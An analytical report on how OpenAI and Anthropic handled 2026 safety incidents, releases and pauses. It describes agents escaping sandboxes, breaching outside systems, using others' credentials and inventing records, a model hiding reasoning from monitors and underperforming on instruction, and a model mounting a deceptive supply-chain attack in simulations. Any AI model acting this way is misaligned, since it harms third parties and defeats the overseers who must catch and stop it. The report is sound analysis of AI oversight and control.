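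OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and restarted on 1 October. In the statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, it said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. That statement could be true even if agents had a difficult route online, or an easy one that set off an alarm. The restart therefore still depended on people stopping a run promptly when an alarm went off.

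#### What a faster switch can fix

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job receives an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request. The job's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. Raj explains that OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the model because research code is scattered and changes often, making it a poor place for a critical safeguard.

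The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored authorisations, which OpenAI uses to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every request fails until it works again. A fault in one service could therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company has accepted this risk so that a model can't escape control by disabling the switch.

The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an order. On 20 September, 149 minutes passed between a person confirming the alert and somebody stopping the run. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if staff had still been unsure whether to use it. OpenAI has since reduced the need for a human decision in such cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's 18 November post, OpenAI says its system now automatically pauses the affected jobs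 when monitoring finds that a model has reached the live internet.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that, in the replay, an alert went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had then taken as long to act as they did on 20 September, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape, more than a day before the breach.

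This is encouraging, but all these times are OpenAI's own figures. The replay was also an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI designed the new system after studying the incident and knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had to catch. A different attack might also move faster. In September, the model received its first answer from outside 12 minutes before anyone received an alert.

### Permission to continue

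An emergency stop does not settle who may restart the run. OpenAI addressed this on 28 September, while its most capable models were still idle, by calling for safety documentation before a developer continues a frontier run. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart a paused run, as well as on whoever wants to begin one.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case for a training run might, in a much simplified form, rest on three claims:

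- The model cannot reach the internet.
- If it does, the monitors will raise an alert quickly.
- After an alert, the run will stop before the model does serious harm.

The incident of 20 September disproved the first claim and supported the second. It left the third in serious doubt because the run continued for two and a half hours, although the model apparently did little damage. Separating the claims helps reviewers see which repairs they should demand. Better sandboxes alone would have addressed only the first claim.

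The staff who lead a run presumably supply most of the evidence for its safety case, since they know the run best. 卜 reports that each of the senior leaders who review the case holds a veto, which puts them in a stronger position than the Safety Advisory Group. But they can't examine every experiment, and every research job with an agent now needs an approved safety case, so one case probably has to cover many similar jobs. The reviewers' control then depends on somebody noticing when a job no longer fits its case.

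After training, a model still has to pass OpenAI's safety reviews before internal use and before release. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the review before internal use matters so much because employees who use a model can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. Such a review has limits, since OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the behaviour that staff later saw in the model that published its results on GitHub.

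The evidence for these decisions is still developing. *How we measure alignment* says that OpenAI counts signs of misbehaviour during training and uses the counts in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. OpenAI also uses auditor agents to provoke misbehaviour, and wants their findings to become a core source of evidence for safety cases. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, so a falling count could mean either that the model behaves better or that the monitors miss more. A reviewer who saw only the count would have trouble knowing whether to use a veto.

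### When to tell the people affected

Stopping a training run protects people from what the model might do next. Anyone whose systems the model has already entered also needs to be told, and legal and policy staff are as involved as engineers in deciding when.

OpenAI was slow to disclose the GitHub episode, taking at least 10 weeks by Transformer's calculation. Transformer points out that in the meantime the company celebrated the same model's mathematical success without mentioning its misbehaviour. Delay can be justified while a flaw is unfixed, because describing it might help somebody exploit it, but OpenAI admitted in September that it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to a system card.

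OpenAI then introduced a framework for publishing such cases more quickly, even before it has fully solved the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag an incident for investigation and ask the company to publish it, and technical staff decide. These staff are well placed to judge whether an account is accurate or would help an attacker, but less so to judge what OpenAI owes an organisation outside the company.

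A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raised that question. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a Medicare portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later depending on when in August it found out, and testified about the incident on 6 October.

A company needs time to establish what an agent did, and its lawyers will worry that a hasty statement may be wrong or admit liability. The operator of a health portal has more urgent needs, such as checking its logs, closing the weakness and finding out whether the agent saw anyone's records. OpenAI could have met its own needs and the operator's by sending a short private warning as soon as it had good reason to suspect that the agent had gained access, and a full account later. The 30-minute rule is based on the same principle that people should act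 on a serious alert before they are certain.

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company had been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face breach. Such a review can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time, so a late warning doesn't always mean the company withheld what it knew. But OpenAI already knew about the Medicare portal incident in August.

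Candour can also hurt a company in court. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the number of incidents found depends partly on how hard a company looks for them. A regulator will probably treat a company more harshly for hiding an incident than for reporting it, so although a lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer to look less closely, the opposite conclusion is at least as reasonable.

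### What outside reviewers could establish

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July breach with OpenAI's cooperation. Because OpenAI could redact their report, some readers objected that it wasn't independent.

On 22 October the two organisations reported that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This matters more for emergency stops than another sandbox vulnerability would, because the 30-minute rule and Control Room both depend on somebody or something noticing a problem.

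OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. The findings suggest that before the autumn OpenAI's leaders had less reliable information about their own agents than they may have believed. For example, staff could have honestly but wrongly told the chief executive that the monitors had detected nothing unusual.

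OpenAI has since agreed to closer scrutiny, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of the model's alignment and one of the monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

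Under the terms Apollo has published, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

That restriction would matter in an inquiry into 20 September. A reviewer could learn from logs when the alert went off and when the run stopped, but would have to ask the people on duty why staff let it continue for two and a half hours. The reviewer would then need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to publish their answers.

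## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released with limits, one withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although it had just given the model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Judging by its version number, GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a modest update.

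### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 6 August, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

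Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different old flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

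OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes longer trials in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

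Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating, since its threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems and its published trials cover one browser and one operating system. It chose the stricter rating instead, in its 1 September post *Path to Astra* (2026). In that post it also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, although it was still running a new round of tests on them. It did not publish the system card until two days later.

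### A Critical model under the old framework

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical, but it rated Astra against the existing threshold. In blog posts and the system card, OpenAI described the safeguards it considered sufficient. It was therefore setting the standard for a Critical model while deciding whether Astra met it.

The old framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule was hard to apply because it depended on when Astra became Critical. If that happened on 1 September, OpenAI had specified the safeguards in time. But Astra became Critical on 6 August by the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI had used for biology, and some development continued that month while staff were still working out the safeguards. An updated framework could have settled which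 date counts.

### Limits on features and customers

A company that thinks a model too dangerous for everyone doesn't have to withhold it from everyone. OpenAI divided Astra's customers into groups:

- Most customers can use it for defensive work such as secure code review, while OpenAI blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.
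- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses more requests.
- A small group of testers could use the advanced cybersecurity features from the start.
- Vetted defenders get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must turn on stronger account security.

OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. The model completed 2.4 percent of these tasks under the default safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. In authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which OpenAI doesn't intend the programme to allow.

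This arrangement gives product staff something to sell and safety staff control over the most dangerous features. Much of the burden falls on legitimate security researchers who don't yet have access. OpenAI admitted before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use of Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says came at "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt long tasks, even those unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task stops if it runs through the API, the connection programmers use.

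SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, measured both sides of the trade-off in biology. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. SecureBio wrote its questions to test the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so ordinary biologists probably run into refusals less often.

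The monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. Some API requests also have no lasting label linking them to one conversation, so although OpenAI still monitors them, it can't piece together the full sequence of events or automatically pause it.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Before it answers or acts, a model like Astra writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. Monitors read this text for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. The monitors become less reliable if the model can control what it writes there, or can do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning.

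Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model before release, and OpenAI published its results with its own:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
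| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when staff told the model to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

Monitors that also see a model's actions do better. When OpenAI staff told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor with access to the full record caught every successful attack. But a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model is unable to give the right one or is withholding it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

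This weakness affects the ratings because OpenAI decides whether a model is High or Critical largely by testing what it can do, which works only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Astra underperformed in these experiments because staff told it to, so they don't show that it would underperform without being told to. In another test, however, simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to write less.

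OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI treats this behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Some of its evidence is good. In a test based on the July breach of Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy outside its assigned task in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. The test measured actions, so Astra couldn't have passed it by writing less incriminating reasoning.

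In a simulation of 54,218 tasks that employees had given an AI coding tool, OpenAI's monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed, because OpenAI identified cases by judging the chain of thought and had found elsewhere that Astra includes less evidence of misbehaviour there. Apollo Research was also cautious about the low rates of misbehaviour it measured, because at the highest effort setting Astra mentioned in 50.6 percent of samples that it might be in a test.

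OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. The next team to report a decline won't know whether it is large enough to stop a release, and OpenAI could set the limit after seeing the result.

Some outside experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that Astra would set a precedent, and that other companies would take its design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a model's internal layers repeatedly and so can do more of the work without writing it down. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI's framework has no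 obvious place for the worry about other companies, since its reviewers assess the risk of OpenAI's own model and not what competitors might copy from it.

### The British simulations

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack outsiders to complete a task. It placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and every tool, so Astra couldn't reach a real system.

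In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra acted maliciously against targets outside the test. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500 runs.

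A clear instruction therefore removed most of the problem. In a group of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra mentioned the scope of the task in its reasoning every time, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results show much less about how it behaves elsewhere. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

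On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out this kind of activity more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra's rate is more than double the one in the system card, so it evidently depends heavily on the set-up. The comparison also conflicts with OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra, that it stays within its limits better than its predecessor. OpenAI's decoy test and AISI's simulation offered different opportunities to exceed those limits, and a model may have learned to avoid one kind but not the other.

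### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of giving up

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra became public on the same day as AISI's report, one day before OpenAI's developer conference. The new model did worse than its predecessor in internal safety tests and did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, described a trade-off in which keeping a model within those limits can make it give up on tasks too easily.

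An agent that meets a barrier, such as a refused login, can stop, look for a permitted alternative or try to get round the barrier. Training that penalises getting round barriers may also discourage the agent from looking for permitted alternatives, because the line between the two is often unclear. A model that stopped at every barrier could get a perfect score on some of OpenAI's tests, but nobody would pay to use it.

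Suppose two versions of a model each run into 1,000 barriers (the numbers here are invented). The cautious version breaks through one and needlessly gives up at 200. The persistent version breaks through 10 and needlessly gives up at 50. With the persistent version, product staff see 150 more finished tasks and safety staff see nine more breaches. It is better if a breach means reading the wrong folder, but much worse if a breach means breaking into another company.

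On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-6 Astra system card about dots, always-on agents that use the model. A week earlier it had added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and GPT-6 Luna, a faster one. It rated both models High, not Critical, for cybersecurity.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Powerful attacks, by users or by the model itself | The model exceeding its authorised limits |
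| Staying within limits, in OpenAI's tests | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reliable enough for release |
| Model customers would otherwise use | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Decision | Release with restricted features | No release in October |

The kind of risk and the available safeguards best explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI can reduce the danger from malicious users by choosing who gets which features. That does little about a model that exceeds its limits on its own, because the model may do so for a trustworthy customer too. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without tools, but the model would then have lost most of its value as an agent.

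The system card supports this explanation. OpenAI justified releasing a model that was harder to monitor by pointing to its better behaviour. If the next version behaved worse, that justification no longer applied, and the monitors were not strong enough to justify a release on their own.

The two decisions are also consistent with what customers would have used instead. If OpenAI had held back GPT-6 Astra, customers would have kept using a model that did worse on most of OpenAI's own alignment tests, whereas holding back GPT-6.1 Astra left them with a model that did better than the withheld one. Having a substitute also reduces the revenue lost by withholding a model, so a reviewer worried only about safety and a manager worried only about revenue could both have supported withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

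There is less evidence that public pressure influenced the decision. Pressure on OpenAI increased in late September, after a model in training reached the internet on the 20th, but no published evidence links this to the decision. The incident may have affected the decision by limiting the time for testing. OpenAI had stopped evaluating its most capable models with tools until 1 October, so if GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them, staff had little time to fix and retest it before an October release.

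### Who decided

No published account appears to name who approved GPT-6 Astra or who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain explained a trade-off behind the second decision, but that doesn't show that she made the decision.

OpenAI reports that an internal Safeguards Report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6 Astra and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. This strongly suggests that the group favoured release, but OpenAI doesn't say so outright or mention any conditions or dissent. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unconfirmed whether the group made a recommendation at all. The group may have advised against release and the chief executive agreed, or the product's managers may have dropped the model before a formal review.

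### Whether withholding an update costs much

A sceptic can say that OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was a minor update to one that had been on sale for less than a month, and an agent that ignores its limits might have annoyed customers. OpenAI had much more at stake with GPT-6 Astra, and it found a way to release that model. The company has not published what either decision cost, so outsiders cannot properly test this argument.

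The sceptic is probably right that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is little evidence of what it would do with a model that was far more useful than its predecessor but slightly worse at staying within its limits. But OpenAI also made sacrifices with GPT-6 Astra, which it delayed and sold without some of its most valuable features.

Small updates should also be judged strictly, because delaying them does little harm and they are easy to approve without enough scrutiny. If each version were allowed to be slightly less reliable than the last, ten versions might add up to a serious decline that nobody had approved. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was also minor, and OpenAI released it because users liked it.

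## Anthropic in 2026: limited release, suspension and a pause on general release

In April 2026, five months before OpenAI restricted the most dangerous features of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic limited access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. In June it launched a public version, Fable 5, but had to withdraw it three days later. It halted some of its tests and training in the summer, and on 30 November it announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models. During the same months it prepared to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November.

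### Mythos Preview for selected organisations

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. AI Central's *Grounded* describes how the company instead used a programme called Project Glasswing to give access to organisations that manage critical infrastructure.

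Anthropic could instead have released the model to everybody, or kept it inside the company until better filters were ready. Letting the organisations with the most to defend use it first gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. But this only works if nobody else can access the model, and an unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

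No published account appears to name who decided to hold the model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate category for cyberattacks, so it probably didn't require the decision. Anthropic deserves more credit for making this sacrifice voluntarily, but the lack of a requirement also means it could release a similar model next time without breaking a rule.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no figure for the loss, and he was defending the company's record. Some of those four months may have gone on testing that any new model needs. Still, that is a long delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

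### Two versions and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched the next generation on 9 June in two versions. Fortune (2026) explains that they had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 had more safety filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations. If a Fable 5 user asked about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the filters sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

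Anthropic treated requests for help developing frontier AI models differently. When Fable 5 detected one, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Developers found the behaviour within hours, and some were furious. Within two days the company apologised and called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to notify users whenever it switched them to Opus 4.8.

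A hidden restriction is harder to get around because users don't know it exists. But a researcher who receives a poor answer can't tell whether the idea was bad or the restriction had weakened the answer. The restriction also made Fable 5 harder for competitors to copy, so it served Anthropic's commercial interest as well as any safety purpose.

### Who took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable the models for all customers to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, according to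 The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and sells its models, had reported a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* relays Anthropic's account that the model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

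Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws. Before the launch, its testers, outside groups and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal, hardly anyone could release a frontier model.

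A senior Trump administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can respond badly to a report about a minor flaw.

Anthropic also reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write similar code. This is the marginal-risk argument. It would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if a Risk Report relied heavily on it, but Anthropic can use it in a public dispute with a government without that approval. The argument alone evidently didn't persuade the Commerce Department, since the controls stayed until Anthropic had made changes.

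#### What ended the suspension

The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 was less restricted than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who these customers were, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique and left Fable 5 itself unchanged. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well it would block techniques nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also promised to test more extensively before releases and began paying outsiders who report jailbreaks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and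 customers began to regain access the next day.

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model, which was less convenient for customers when it returned. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that the company expected the new classifier to block harmless requests more often. According to RANE (2026), some routine coding and debugging requests went to Opus 4.8 after the change.

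Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government could therefore both block the model and let it proceed. It also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, without giving specific details of its concern in the order. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, so by the end of June both companies had reason to consider the government's reaction before a launch.

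### The summer incidents and pauses

In July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. As in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the harm came from testing rather than a release.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It continued some training and kept its models on sale.

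Halting the evaluations involved a trade-off even in terms of safety. It protected other organisations from another break-in, but during the halt Anthropic learned less about what its models could do. Anthropic could have learned more by continuing in more tightly sealed environments. That would have required confidence that the environments would stay sealed, which few people would have shared after the July disclosures.

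The problem also appeared outside Anthropic's own tests. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. The blog doesn't break down the runs by model, so these numbers don't give a failure rate for Mythos 5. But they suggest that better test set-ups alone would not have been enough.

The transfer of 150 engineers was noticeable but not enormous, at roughly 3 percent of Anthropic's staff. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Reliability work also keeps paying customers happy, so not all of the 150 can count as additional safety staff. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose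 ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

Again, the company has not said publicly which executive ordered the pauses or whether anyone opposed them.

### The share offering as a pressure

On 1 June, eight days before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A company preparing for an IPO wants successful launches, because new models support its share price, and it wants to avoid a scandal before the sale.

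In its prospectus, Anthropic described the pressure to keep releasing models. According to Wang and Soni, it wrote that new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a company can stay at the frontier only with a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It called safety work resource-intensive and its return uncertain. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admitted new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

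Anthropic had also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, and most of that commitment could not be cancelled, according to The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. The company can afford the agreements if it keeps growing, which requires competitive models.

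But the new shareholders can't force faster releases by voting, because the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many shares Anthropic issues. Investors can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money or to pay staff in shares.

The same arrangement limits the LTBT. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Amodei, as one of the founders, might therefore be able to go ahead with something the trustees opposed, but he would need the support of many of his colleagues.

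### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay, which argued for slowing the industry down. He announced three measures that affect different stages of a model's life. One delays pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. Another restricts the use of new models to develop better ones.

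| Measure | What can continue | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models; limited access, as with Mythos 5.2 | Better classifiers for spotting misuse |
| Pretraining of the next frontier model moved from November to January | Smaller-scale research | Enough progress on security and alignment by January |
| No use of a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety work | 14 days |

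The pause applies to general release, so limited access appears to remain possible. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, and did not stop its employees from using new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei's statement that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays".

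Amodei said no incident had caused the delay in training. He wrote that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Anthropic is using the time to build isolated computing clusters that make a model's weights harder to steal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

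Evidence from METR suggested that a delay could be useful. METR had spent August to October inside Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 percent of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. If progress has doubled in speed, safety staff have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. The 14-day rule is aimed at the loop in which each model helps build the next, though two weeks is a short time to study a new model.

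The essay also gives outsiders little to check. Anthropic decides whether its classifiers are good enough, whether January's progress is sufficient, and whether a given experiment counts as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

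#### Who took part

Amodei spoke for the company, and his essay is the main source for the decision. According to Freedom Bunker, one of the steps he listed was a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, which the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off. This gives the officer a role before a model exists, when stopping wastes the least work. The sign-off requirement doesn't show whether the officer asked for the delay or only approved it.

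None of the accounts of the essay mentions the board or the LTBT taking part. Anthropic's policy wouldn't normally require the company to get their approval to slow down. But the trustees could have asked for the delay informally, or heard about it only afterwards.

#### Why after the offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised about $81 billion, and the company announced the pause 11 days later. Critics noted that it had released its best models ten days before the listing but decided soon after it that waiting was better.

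Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October, when its public prospectus disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches, though scornful of the essay, accepts this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The October disclosure also counts against the suggestion, quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic missed its schedule and afterwards described the delay as restraint.

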